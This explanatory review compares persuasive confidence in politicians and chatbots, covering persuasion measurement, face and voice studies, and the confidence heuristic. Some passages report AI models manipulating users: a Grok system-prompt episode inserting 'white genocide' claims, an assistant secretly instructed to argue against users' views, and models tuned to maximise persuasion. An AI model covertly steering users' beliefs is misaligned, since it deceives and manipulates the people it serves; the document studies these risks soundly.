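# Persuasive confidence in politicians and in language models: mechanisms, evidence and safeguards

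## What persuasive confidence is and how persuasion is measured

Persuasive confidence is the outward show of certainty and competence that makes a speaker more convincing, whether or not the speaker is right. For example, a moderator in a televised debate asks whether a cap on rents would make housing cheaper, and a candidate looks into the camera and immediately says yes, within a year. Later that night, a viewer asks a chatbot the same question and within seconds gets four tidy paragraphs that also begin with a firm yes. The viewer can see and hear the candidate, and a rival is there to object, whereas the chatbot uses only text and nobody else is in the conversation. Both answers may leave the viewer surer about rent caps, even though the viewer hasn't checked either one.

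Researchers in political communication have studied confident politicians for decades, while most of the large experiments on chatbots date from 2024 or later. Comparing the two bodies of research requires careful use of terms, because everyday language often blurs the differences between being right, being competent, sounding confident and being believed.

Confidence is distinct from correctness, competence and belief. Correctness applies to a claim, so the claim that a rent cap lowers rents is correct if rents fall because of the cap. Competence belongs to the speaker and shows only over many questions, since a good housing economist is sometimes wrong and someone who knows little sometimes guesses right. Confidence, in the sense used here, lies in the delivery, such as a steady voice or a written reply without "perhaps", while belief is the listener's response. Calibration is the match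 between how confident a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. A forecaster who says "90% sure" and turns out right nine times in ten is well calibrated. Listeners who use the confidence heuristic treat the more confident speaker as more likely to be right. This rule of thumb works well when speakers are calibrated and badly when they bluff.

People's beliefs can end up far from the truth when they have no way to check what they are told. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then let them discuss some of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. When the students never learned the correct answers, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. The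 researchers treat the two as equally persuasive, so the gap is not evidence that wrong answers persuade better. The questions were also hard, and a separate group of students got only 47% of them right, about what guessing would produce. The result is therefore a poor guide to how people handle claims they know something about, but a fair guide to how the viewer with the rent question might respond, since that viewer can't check the answer either.

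### Two routes from message to attitude

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines an attitude as a person's general evaluation of something, and persuasion as any change in attitude that a communication causes. It describes two routes to persuasion, which are psychology's standard explanation for why delivery can move people. On the central route, the listener compares each argument with what they already know. On the peripheral route, the listener relies on a simple cue, such as the speaker's attractiveness or expertise, without examining the merits of the case.

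Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and checks each option against what she remembers. The other hasn't, and guesses "b" because "c" has already come up twice. The unprepared student may be thinking hard, but not about the subject. Which route a listener takes depends on motivation (whether the issue matters to them) and ability (whether they have the time, knowledge and quiet to think it through). The routes are the two ends of a scale, and the less a listener weighs the arguments, the more cues influence them. Petty and Cacioppo also hold that attitudes formed by weighing arguments last longer, guide behaviour better and are more resistant to counterargument.

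*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) had made a very similar distinction between "systematic" processing of a message and "heuristic" processing, in which people apply rules such as "experts can be trusted". In its first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator gave either two or six arguments for sleeping much less than eight hours or for a three-term academic year. The administrator had just praised or insulted undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss the same topic later (the involved group), while the others expected to discuss a different one (the uninvolved group). Involved students changed their opinions more when they read six arguments, and the administrator's likability made no difference to them. Uninvolved students changed their opinions more when the administrator was likable, and the number of arguments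 made no reliable difference. About ten days later, the opinion change that likability had produced in uninvolved students had shrunk from 2.59 to 1.65 points on a 15-point scale, while involved students had held roughly steady.

The results fit the theory, but the statistical evidence is weak given how famous the experiment is. A direct test did not show that involvement changed the effect of likability or of the number of arguments. The same test succeeded in a second experiment, which compared one argument from a likable speaker with five from an unlikable one. Among its 80 students, the uninvolved were clearly more persuaded by the likable speaker, while the involved were only slightly more persuaded by the five arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) similarly found that when a proposal mattered little to the audience, an expert source was more persuasive whether the arguments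 were good or bad.

The same feature of a speech can persuade as content or as a cue, so arguments can't simply be classed as content and tone as cue. Chaiken used the number of arguments to stand for content, but an audience can also treat the number itself as a cue. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, report that adding weak reasons to a message makes it more persuasive when the audience is not thinking hard, and less persuasive when it is. Petty and Cacioppo's example is a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker worried about tar might read each reason, while a teenage non-smoker might only notice that there are twenty.

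A confident manner can also work in more than one way. A candidate's firm "yes" may be only a cue to a distracted viewer, but it is real evidence about rents to someone who knows that this candidate hedges when unsure. The speaker's standing can also change how much the listener thinks, since people read a message more closely when they doubt the source's honesty. High standing can even make a message less persuasive. Petty and Briñol describe experiments on a fictitious painkiller in which readers learned only after the message whether a federal research agency or a 14-year-old student had written it. Naming the agency made the message more persuasive when its arguments were strong but less persuasive when they were weak, because readers who had already found fault with the message became more confident in their objections.

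Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) went further and challenged the division itself. They argued that there is a single route, in which "she is an expert" and "rents fell in the last city that tried it" are both evidence from which a listener may draw a conclusion. Evidence differs in how much effort it takes to use. On either account, the wording of a message does not reveal how it persuaded people, so researchers have to vary something else, typically the quality of the arguments, and see whether the audience responds to the difference. If strong and weak arguments persuade equally well, the audience is not weighing them.

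### Language models, post-training and prompting

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a system that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. It writes by repeatedly predicting and adding a small piece of text. The initial training makes the model fluent and gives it a great deal of knowledge, but doesn't make it a helpful assistant. Developers do that through post-training, in which they train the model further on chosen examples, or on scores for its replies, until it behaves as they want. They can also guide it by prompting, which means writing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. Prompting costs less than further training and doesn't change the model itself. Users usually can't see the company's standing instructions, which are called the system prompt.

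Prompting and post-training can each turn a general assistant into an advocate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used both. In one kind of post-training, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In another, they trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a given reply would shift the listener's view. At each turn the chatbot drafted a dozen or more replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. (They count this as post-training, although it filters the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself.) Their prompts used eight strategies. The simplest was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible; others were to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values,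 or supply facts and evidence.

### How an experiment turns a conversation into a number

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a good example of how persuasion is measured. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with statements on a political issue, on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in a text box. A computer then assigned them at random to different conditions. Most had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a set position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered the same attitude questions again. Because the assignment was random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and stubbornness, so a difference between their final answers can be attributed to the conversation.

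In a hypothetical experiment, 2,000 people rate how much they agree with the statement "The city should cap rents". Half then talk to a chatbot that argues for the cap, and the other half talk to one that discusses gardening.

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the cap | 45 | 56 |
| Chatbot talks about gardening | 45 | 47 |

The first group rose by 11 points, but the gardening group, which heard nothing about rents, also rose by 2, perhaps because people kept thinking about the question. The persuasive effect is therefore the difference between the groups afterwards, 56 − 47 = 9 percentage points, rather than the full 11. Real groups rarely start exactly level, so researchers also adjust for each person's first answer, which makes the estimate more precise.

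Nine points is an average shift, so it doesn't tell us what share of people changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by 9 points, or three in ten may have moved by 30 while the rest stayed put. Percentage points are also different from per cent. The 2025 study reports that one prompt was 27% more persuasive than another, but their effects were 10.60 and 8.34 points, a difference of 2.26 points.

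Many studies instead report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 30 points in the rent example, the effect is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.30 standard deviations. In a city where opinions were closer together, with a standard deviation of 18 points, the same nine points would be 0.50 standard deviations. This unit lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but it doesn't show how many points opinions moved.

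The same result can look modest or dramatic depending on the unit. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations. That is 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper also treated one of its three questions as an imaginary ballot, counting supporters as "yes" and everyone else as "no", and found an effect of 21 percentage points. This measure captures only changes between "yes" and "no", so it includes a small move from neutral to mild support but misses a large move from strong to mild opposition.

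The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic. Velez and colleagues had theirs discuss impressions of autumn. These designs remove the effects of chatting itself, including a pleasant mood or a wish to be agreeable to a polite partner. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the control group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page, so the measured effect includes those influences.

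Comparisons between people and machines need the same caution. The benchmark's human advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while its chatbots held conversations with a median of seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. Any difference in their persuasiveness is therefore partly due to the length and format of the exchange. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues makes a cleaner comparison because its human persuaders typed in the same kind of chat window as the models.

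Dropouts are a less obvious problem. If the people who most dislike being argued with leave halfway, those who remain will look more persuaded than the full group was. In the 2025 study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, at somewhat different rates across conditions. The main findings held when the researchers reran the analysis as if everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

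### Persuasion on instruction and persuasion by the way

In nearly all these experiments, researchers instruct the model to change someone's mind. Most people use chatbots for things like a recipe, a diagnosis or help with a letter, and no one has instructed the model to persuade them. The model may still influence them through what it recommends, what it leaves out and how confident it sounds. Researchers know much less about this incidental persuasion.

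Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in simulated conversations. They turned popular Reddit posts into questions and had five models answer them over several turns. They then used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the techniques in the replies. All but three of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of the human comments on the same posts. Appeals to logic were the most common, appearing in 68.9% of the model replies and 22.6% of the human comments.

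These figures describe style. No human took part in the chats, so there was no attitude to measure before or after. The list of techniques is also broad enough to include encouragement and logical appeal, and it seems hard to give decent advice without using one or the other. The study shows that models use persuasive techniques without being told to. Testing whether those techniques change anyone's attitude would require an uninstructed model, a real user, and measurements of the user's attitude before and after the chat.

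A language model can also follow a hidden instruction to persuade while helping with ordinary tasks. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer its users by rewriting a system prompt. For their own field experiment, they built a subtler version, a general-purpose assistant secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This looks like incidental persuasion to the user, but it is instructed persuasion because someone chose the target and the direction.

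## Snap judgments of competence from faces and short video clips

The viewer of the rent debate may form an impression of the candidate's competence by sight, before hearing a word about rents. Such an impression comes from what psychologists call a thin slice, a sample of someone's appearance or behaviour that lasts from a fraction of a second to a few minutes. Examples include a head shot on a leaflet and ten seconds of a debate with the sound off. Strangers' judgments from thin slices match election results more often than random guesses would. Researchers disagree about how much these impressions influence the results, and the answer affects what to expect of chatbots, which usually have no face.

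### Photographs of candidates

In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, Todorov and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of black-and-white head shots, each of the winner and runner-up in a US congressional race, without names or parties, and asked which candidate looked more competent. They excluded a participant's answer for any race in which the participant recognised a face. The candidate judged more competent won 71.6% of 95 Senate races and 66.8% of 600 House races, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Participants judged the 2004 candidates before election day, so the results can't have influenced them.

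When 40 participants saw each pair of faces for only one second, their competence judgments matched the results of 67.6% of the Senate races, almost as many as with unlimited time.

The judgment also seems to concern competence in particular, rather than a general liking for a face. Participants rated candidates on seven traits, and their ratings of competence, intelligence and leadership tended to rise and fall together. The average of those three had a correlation of 0.58 with the difference in votes (0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one). Ratings of honesty, trustworthiness, charisma and likability did not predict votes. Competence ratings still did after the researchers controlled for the candidates' apparent age, attractiveness and familiarity.

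Todorov and colleagues also asked people whom they would vote for based only on the photographs. Apparent competence had a correlation of 0.83 with these hypothetical votes and 0.56 with real votes. Real voters usually know a candidate's party and something of the candidate's record. The researchers think this knowledge weakens the first impression without erasing it.

Ballew and Todorov (2007), in *Predicting political elections from rapid and unreflective face judgments*, cut the exposure to a tenth of a second, after which a grey pattern replaced the faces. Their 120 students judged the candidates in 89 races for state governor. One group saw each pair for a tenth of a second, another for a quarter of a second, and another for as long as they liked. The majority's choice had won in 59.6%, 68.5% and 62.9% of the races respectively. The 59.6% figure is weak evidence on its own, because guessing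 would produce a result that far from 50% almost one time in ten, and the usual threshold is one in twenty. But the differences between the groups were no larger than chance could explain, and together the groups picked 64.0% of the winners.

Careful thought may even have made the forecasts worse. In a second experiment, on 55 races between candidates of the same sex and ethnicity, students given a quarter of a second picked 67.3% of the winners, those given a two-second deadline picked 65.5%, and those told to think carefully picked 60.0%. A race-by-race comparison can't rule out chance, but a comparison across students did find that the careful ones did worse. Ballew and Todorov suggest that the automatic impression tracks votes and that deliberation only adds noise to it. The experiment measured how often students picked the winner, not how well the winners governed, so it doesn't show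 that quick judges are better at spotting competence.

The figures near 70% also come from pooling many people's judgments, and individuals are less accurate. In the first governors' experiment, the average student picked the winner only 57% of the time. *Cultural effects on the association between election outcomes and face-based trait inferences* (Lin, Adolphs and Alvarez, 2017) gives the equivalent figures for the original Senate study as 59% for the 2000 and 2002 races and 53% for 2004. Pooling can improve accuracy because it cancels out individual quirks. Suppose 40 people judge three races, and 24, 22 and 18 of them pick the eventual winner. They are right in 64 of 120 judgments, or 53%, but the majority is right in two of the three races. This makes pooled judgments useful for forecasting, but persuasion happens to one viewer at a time, and one viewer's impression matches the result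 only slightly more often than chance.

### Ten seconds of debate

Official photographs vary in quality, and a well-funded campaign can hire a better photographer. Benjamin and Shapiro, in *Thin-Slice Forecasts of Gubernatorial Elections* (2009), avoided this problem by taking both candidates' clips from the same televised debate, with the same stage, lighting and cameras. Their 264 participants, nearly all Harvard students, watched ten-second clips from 58 elections for governor and guessed who had won, with a dollar at stake. Benjamin and Shapiro excluded participants' guesses about candidates they recognised.

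With the sound off, an average of 58% of participants guessed the winner. The percentage who expected the Democrat to win explained about 22% of the variation in Democrats' vote shares.

In elections left out of the calculation, guesses based on ten seconds of silent video explained about 19% of the variation in election results, while growth in state income explained about 2%. Incumbency explained 23%, and the gap in campaign spending explained 33%. The guesses also overlapped with this political information. Adding them to Benjamin and Shapiro's model of incumbency, spending and the state's voting history raised the share of variation explained by only about 2 percentage points.

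Hearing what the candidates said did not help participants pick the winner. In the first round of sessions, some clips were silent, some had full sound, and others had muffled sound that conveyed pitch and tone but no intelligible words. Participants picked the winner 57% of the time from silent and muffled clips, and 53% of the time from clips with full sound. The drop is small and was not distinguishable from chance across the 33 elections in that round, so it's safer to conclude that the words added nothing than that they made the guesses worse. Participants felt surer of their guesses when they could hear the words. They were also better at identifying the Democrat, doing so 58% of the time with full sound and 52% with silent clips.

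As a side check in the same study, ten research assistants rated how confident each candidate looked. Their ratings agreed fairly well, but the gap in apparent confidence between candidates was unrelated to the vote or to the participants' guesses. Participants' own ratings of the candidates' likability, attractiveness and leadership accounted for about a third of the guesses' accuracy, and the rest remains unexplained. Persuasive confidence, as defined earlier, includes a show of certainty and a show of competence. The thin-slice studies support a link between votes and looking competent, but this check gives no support for a link between votes and looking certain.

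### How general is the pattern?

Many studies have repeated the exercise in other countries and for other kinds of leader. *How static facial cues relate to real-world leaders' success* (Giacomin and Rule, 2020) pooled research on leaders across many fields. Facial cues that suggested qualities people want in a leader correlated at 0.26 with being chosen and succeeding (margin of error 0.21 to 0.31). Squaring the correlation shows that it accounts for about 7% of the variation.

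The estimate depends on how one combines the studies. The figure of 0.26 comes from a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between studies, so it gives small studies a fair amount of weight. A fixed-effects model, which assumes a single true effect and gives the largest studies most of the weight, yields a correlation of 0.16. The gap suggests that the larger studies found weaker links, so the most striking results from small samples warrant caution.

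Evidence from outside the West is less settled. *Competence Judgments Based on Facial Appearance Are Better Predictors of American Elections* (Lin and colleagues) compared how Koreans and Americans judged candidates from both countries. The candidates Korean participants thought more competent won 61.9% of the American races but only 50.0% of the Korean ones. American participants' choices won 60.3% and 52.9%, respectively. Both groups relied on facial competence in imaginary elections, so the study concluded that Koreans vote on it only when they have no other information.

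Lin and colleagues then ran their own comparison with 40 white and 40 Korean participants in California. They used the same Korean photographs and found almost no difference between the countries: agreement was 54.6% with American results and 54.2% with Korean ones. They mainly blame the order of the photographs in the earlier study, where every Korean participant saw the American candidates first.

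That explanation is incomplete, because the earlier study did vary the order for its American participants, and they also showed a gap of more than seven points. The two studies' results also differ more for the American races than for the Korean ones. Each study drew its American races at random from the same database, and the later study's 45 pairs are few enough for the draw to affect the result. Testing 80 people on the same 45 races can show that people agree about those faces, but another 45 races might produce a different result.

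The link between other traits and winning varied more clearly by country. Candidates who looked open-minded won 55.5% of the Korean races and 49.5% of the American ones, and the difference appeared whether Korean or white participants judged the faces. The same facial appearance may therefore help a candidate in one country but make little difference in another.

### Do looks win votes?

Strangers could predict elections from faces even if faces had no influence on voters. If polished, competent-looking people prefer to run where their party has a good chance, they will win more often even when voters decide purely by party. Strangers could then pick out likely winners from photographs.

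Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009), in *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, found signs of this kind of selection. Across 972 candidates for Congress, the party that didn't hold the seat tended to run more competent-looking candidates in more competitive races. They estimated that a Senate challenger's face made a difference of about 4 points among independents and 1 to 3 points among partisans, after allowing for the competitiveness of the race and voters' party loyalties. The challenger's face didn't decide whether the incumbent won in any of the 99 Senate elections they studied. They published a corrigendum in 2010, so the 2009 figures are best read as approximate.

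Selection probably doesn't fully explain why these snap judgments predict election results. If parties saved their most appealing candidates for races they expected to win, the guesses in the debate-clip study should also have correlated with earlier signs of party strength. Benjamin and Shapiro found no reliable link with the party's vote in the previous election, its historical average, or the state of the economy. Ballew and Todorov likewise found that judgments of facial competence predicted the winner about as often in races that an incumbent won (67.7%) as in the others (62.9%). However, a party's local organisers may know things about a race that researchers haven't measured, and these checks can't rule out selection based on that knowledge.

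If candidates' looks influence votes, the voters who respond to them should be those who see the candidates but know little else about them. *Looking the Part* (Lenz and Lawson, 2011) tested this with a large survey from the 2006 elections, which measured political knowledge and asked about half its respondents how much television they had watched in the past week. The paper combined the survey with face ratings that Ballew and Todorov had collected before those elections, for 35 governors' races and 29 Senate races.

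The results were as predicted. Among the least informed quarter of respondents, a 10-point advantage in looks (ten more raters in a hundred calling the candidate more competent) was associated with 1.1 extra points of support for a candidate for governor among those who watched relatively little television, and 3.2 points among those who watched more. In Senate races, the figures were 4 and 5.5 points. The amount of television watched made no consistent difference among better-informed respondents.

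*Face value*, from MIT News, gives a more detailed breakdown of the same study. The table lists the extra support, in percentage points, associated with a 10-point advantage in looks.

| Political knowledge | Little or no television | Average viewing | Most television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Middle half | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Lawson argues for a causal reading on the grounds that if voters were responding to some other quality that happens to go with good looks, well-informed voters should notice it at least as readily. The pattern also held when the researchers controlled for campaign spending, incumbency, experience and education, which makes a purely accidental link less plausible. But the researchers did not assign people to watch television, so heavy viewers who know little about politics may differ from other voters in ways that the survey missed. Their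 reports of their own viewing are also probably imprecise.

Lin and colleagues describe a study in which researchers polled registered voters over the internet and randomly gave them either a standard ballot or one with the candidates' photographs. Better-looking candidates did better on the ballots with photographs, especially among voters who knew little. Selection can't explain this result, because both versions listed the same candidates, with the same parties and campaigns. In general elections, the photographs did not seem to influence well-informed voters, but in primaries they influenced even well-informed voters and strong partisans.

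The ballot experiment is the best evidence that candidates' looks can change votes, but it doesn't measure how many votes they change in an ordinary election. It showed people the candidates' faces as they voted, and some of those voters might otherwise never have seen them. Looks would also have influenced some voters who used a standard ballot, since many had presumably seen the candidates on television or on a leaflet.

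Lawson told MIT News that among poorly informed voters the effect is roughly as large as that of incumbency, while Atkinson and colleagues found that a challenger's face never decided a race. These findings can be reconciled because a large effect among some voters can shrink to a few points across the whole electorate, and few Senate races are close enough for a few points to matter.

### Do competent-looking candidates perform better?

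Voting on looks would be less worrying if looks revealed ability, but Todorov and colleagues found no good evidence that people can read character from a face. They recall that Charles Darwin nearly missed his voyage on the *Beagle* because the captain thought his nose showed a lack of energy and determination. In 2011, Lenz and Lawson described the research on whether looks reveal ability as mixed, and noted that nobody had yet examined whether appealing-looking candidates made more effective public servants.

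The pooled evidence on leaders suggests that their faces are more closely related to popularity than to performance. Giacomin and Rule found larger correlations when success was measured by other people's opinions of a leader than when it was measured by external results. We would expect this pattern if a competent-looking face mostly helps someone get the job.

*Snap Judgments* (Casey, 2017) reports evidence that judgments from faces can be informative. The study took place where the media are weak and many voters see a candidate only in the photograph on the ballot. Judgments from photographs alone identified the politicians who diverted less public money to their own use, and did so better than a set of professional qualifications. Candidates with more electable faces also seemed to be more persuasive speakers. But neither faces nor qualifications identified the politicians who worked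 harder.

Casey's result is a reason not to dismiss first impressions as pure error. But it is one study in an unusual setting, and it concerns honesty with public money, which is a different quality from knowing whether a rent cap will work. The candidate's face is at best very weak evidence about whether a viewer should believe them about rents.

### What a chatbot has in place of a face

A text-only chatbot has no face for people to judge. Written conversations with chatbots still persuaded people in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, so the studies of candidates' looks can't explain how text models persuade.

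Users presumably still form a first impression. Before they weigh any claims, they see the product's name, the speed of the reply and its tidy layout, any of which might suggest competence. Long, factual replies might do so too. Regular users can also draw on a history of earlier answers, which most voters lack when they first see a candidate for governor. Someone who has had good help from a chatbot with forty recipes and a tax form has some evidence of its competence, but none that concerns rents, and may trust its answers about rents anyway.

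The debate clips are only partly comparable to a text chat with a language model. A text chat has words but no picture, the reverse of a silent clip, and Benjamin and Shapiro did not test transcripts. Their finding that words did not improve participants' guesses is also limited, because participants were guessing how other people had voted. A speech can change a listener's mind about housing without helping the listener predict an election.

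A talking avatar gives a language model a face. The avatar is a computer-generated figure that speaks the model's text in a synthetic voice, with matching lip movements. Viewers then see something like a candidate, but the evidence from real candidates applies only by analogy, and there are several reasons to be cautious about using it.

A developer has far more freedom to choose a face than a party, which must pick from the people willing to run. The developer can generate a hundred faces, have people rate them, and keep the one that looks most competent. If ratings follow a bell curve, the better of two random faces will score about 0.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. A developer could also adjust individual features. *Face-to-face* reports that a wide mouth and tall eyes went with more votes both in an experiment and in German federal elections.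 Thin eyebrows helped in the experiment, where the votes were imaginary, but not in the election data, so a face that does well in testing may still fail in use.

An avatar also differs from a candidate in that it usually appears alone. In the studies of American races, participants judged two rivals, and Ballew and Todorov stress that competence in their experiments was always relative. A candidate who looks competent next to one opponent may look ordinary next to another. Users may compare an avatar with other chatbots, with human experts or with nothing in particular, and it's unclear which comparison would set the standard.

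Voting for a person also differs from agreeing with a claim. A voter can reasonably ask whether a candidate seems fit for office, because the office goes to the person, but the truth about rent caps doesn't depend on who explains it. A competent-looking face could still increase agreement through the peripheral route described earlier, just as an expert source persuades people who have little stake in the subject. If so, an avatar's looks should matter most to users who know and care little about the topic.

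An avatar that looks competent is evidence of its developer's choices, but not of the quality of the model's answers. The developer can put the same face on a good model or a bad one, and can replace the model without changing the face. Casey's voters, by contrast, may have picked up a real link between a politician's appearance and conduct.

A direct test of an avatar's persuasive effect would keep the model's words and voice the same and change only the picture. Some participants would see a competent-looking face, others a less competent-looking one, and others no face, and everyone would rate the rent cap before and after. The researchers would also need to measure how much participants already knew about housing. If the competent-looking face mainly swayed those who knew little, its effect would resemble the one that candidates' looks seem to have had on the least informed television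 viewers in 2006.

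## Confident voices and confident wording in human speakers

A viewer of the rent debate can judge the candidate's certainty from the voice as well as from the words "yes, within a year". A text chatbot has only the words, so how much of a human speaker's persuasive confidence carries over to it depends partly on whether voice or wording persuades people more.

### Why people trust confident speakers

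Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested the confidence heuristic on college students. The students compared two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the extreme adviser gave bolder probabilities and was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. In an early announcement of the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that two thirds would rather hire that adviser, although both had correctly predicted the direction of the same number of the 24 stocks.

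The students thought the extreme adviser knew more, and in one experiment they also thought this adviser had been right about more stocks. Both beliefs went with a preference for that adviser.

An invented example shows why the heuristic of trusting the more confident speaker often works. Suppose people who say "I am certain" are right 85% of the time, and those who say "I think" are right 60% of the time. One speaker of each kind answers a yes-or-no question, their errors are unrelated, and they disagree. The chance that the certain speaker is right and the other wrong is 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34, and the chance of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09. A listener who sides with the certain speaker will therefore be right in 0.34 ÷ 0.43, or 79%, of such disagreements. A bluffer can exploit this heuristic by saying "I am certain" without being as accurate as the people who usually say it.

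Suppose another speaker always says "I am certain" but is right only 70% of the time. Listeners expect 85 correct answers in a hundred, so they over-trust this speaker by 15 percentage points. They under-trust a cautious speaker, who always says "I think" and is right 75% of the time, by 15 points. When the two disagree, listeners who use the heuristic believe the one who sounds certain, who is right in only 44% of those disagreements.

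Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, explain that it makes sense to defer to a confident speaker when most speakers' confidence matches what they know and when speaker and listener want the same outcome. If two friends are choosing a restaurant and one has heard good reports of a particular place, the other does well to go along with the friend who sounds surer. A customer has no such reason to trust a confident used-car dealer. A political candidate falls somewhere in between. Candidate and voter may both want cheaper housing, but the candidate also wants the vote, and sounding sure that a housing policy will work may help to win it whether or not the policy works.

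Pulford and colleagues then tested the heuristic on pairs of students who earned the most when both picked the correct answer. In an experiment with 56 students, each pair had to find a suspect among nine photographs. One partner had a police-style composite picture that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had a poor one. The partner with the better picture prevailed in 61% of trials and the other partner in 32%. When 82 students did a simpler task, comparing the sizes of shapes, the figures were 86% and 8%.

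These results show that the better-informed student usually prevailed, but they don't isolate the effect of confidence. A student with a good picture could also describe the suspect's ears and eyebrows, and those details may have persuaded the partner. The students rated their confidence after the discussion, so the ratings partly reflect what their partners had told them. The shape task supports the heuristic better because participants had so little to argue about.

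People also differ in how far they follow the heuristic. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. Price and Stone, however, had found signs that students who enjoy effortful thinking leaned more towards the overconfident adviser. Perhaps people can enjoy thinking without tending to question a first impression. Sah and MacCoun (2011), in *Unconvinced but Persuaded*, argue that people care more about calibration than about confidence, which matters when a confident speaker makes a visible mistake.

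### How speakers use their voices to persuade

The voice is hard to study separately from the words because people who feel sure usually choose different words as well. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, solved this by having people read the same text aloud twice, once normally and once in a way that might persuade a listener. Each listener heard one of the recordings. The speakers weren't actors and could use any vocal style they liked.

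The table shows the results of four experiments. The first three rows give average ratings on a seven-point scale, and the last gives the share of listeners who chose the task the speaker recommended.

| Listeners | What the speaker recommended | Normal voice | Persuasive voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 713 | A television, from a script | 5.01 | 5.17 |
| 1,104 | A television, from a script | 4.78 | 4.98 |
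| 1,086 | A short task, in the speaker's own words | 4.51 | 4.86 |
| 1,313 | A short task, in the speaker's own words | 76% | 81% |

The persuasive voice did better every time, but by small amounts. The differences in the first three rows are between 0.15 and 0.28 standard deviations, and the smallest was barely statistically significant. The last experiment is weaker evidence about speakers in general because it used recordings from only two speakers, whom the researchers chose because their changes in loudness were typical.

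Knowing about the persuasion attempt did not seem to protect listeners from the effect of the voice. Some of the 713 listeners saw a notice that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer. It made them like the television less, but the researchers found no sign that it weakened the effect of the voice. In both experiments with the task, listeners noticed that the persuasive speakers were trying to influence them but were still persuaded. Those in the final experiment also rated the persuasive speakers as more sincere.

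In the recordings, speakers spoke louder, varied their loudness more and raised their pitch when trying to persuade. Only loudness and its variation were linked to more favourable ratings. Average loudness rose only slightly, from 70.9 to 71.9 decibels among 44 speakers with clip-on microphones. Accounting for both loudness measures reduced the standardised effect of the persuasive voice only from 0.10 to 0.09, so most of what made these voices persuasive remains unidentified.

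Van Zant and Berger think the persuasive voice works by making speakers seem confident. Listeners rated the persuasive readers as more confident, and in the mediation analyses these ratings accounted for much or all of the effect. However, a mediation analysis can't rule out that listeners rated the reviewer as more confident because they already liked the television being reviewed.

In the final experiment, confidence seemed to persuade because listeners concluded that the speaker really liked the task. Perceived competence did not separately predict their choices. A speaker's enthusiasm is useful evidence about whether a task is fun, but not about whether a rent cap works. Van Zant and Berger suggest that other vocal cues, such as a faster pace and fewer pauses, may matter more when listeners want to know whether a claim is accurate.

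### Vocal pitch and votes

Research on voices in politics has focused on pitch, how high or low a voice sounds. For *Sounds like a winner* (2012), researchers digitally altered recordings of people asking for the listener's vote, making a higher and a lower version of each. The paper reports that both men and women preferred to vote for the lower version, whether the speaker was male or female.

*Perceptions of Competence, Strength, and Age Influence Voters to Select Leaders* (Klofstad, Anderson and Nowicki, 2015) repeated the exercise with 803 adults from across the United States, rather than the students used in earlier experiments. Each participant heard five pairs of recordings, all of men or all of women. When the speakers were men, participants chose the lower-pitched version about 60% of the time. When the speakers were women, male participants chose it 67% of the time and female participants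 76%. Participants also thought the lower-pitched versions sounded stronger, more competent and older. Of these three perceptions, age had the weakest link to votes.

These percentages greatly overstate what pitch could do in an election. Participants had to choose between two versions of the same voice without knowing the speaker's party, policies or record, so they had almost nothing but pitch to judge by. The difference in pitch was also large, at nearly six semitones for the men's voices, which averaged 91 hertz in one version and 127 in the other. People trying to persuade in Van Zant and Berger's microphone study raised their pitch by less than one semitone. The voting experiments are therefore informative about differences between candidates, but not about what one candidate could gain by trying to sound deeper.

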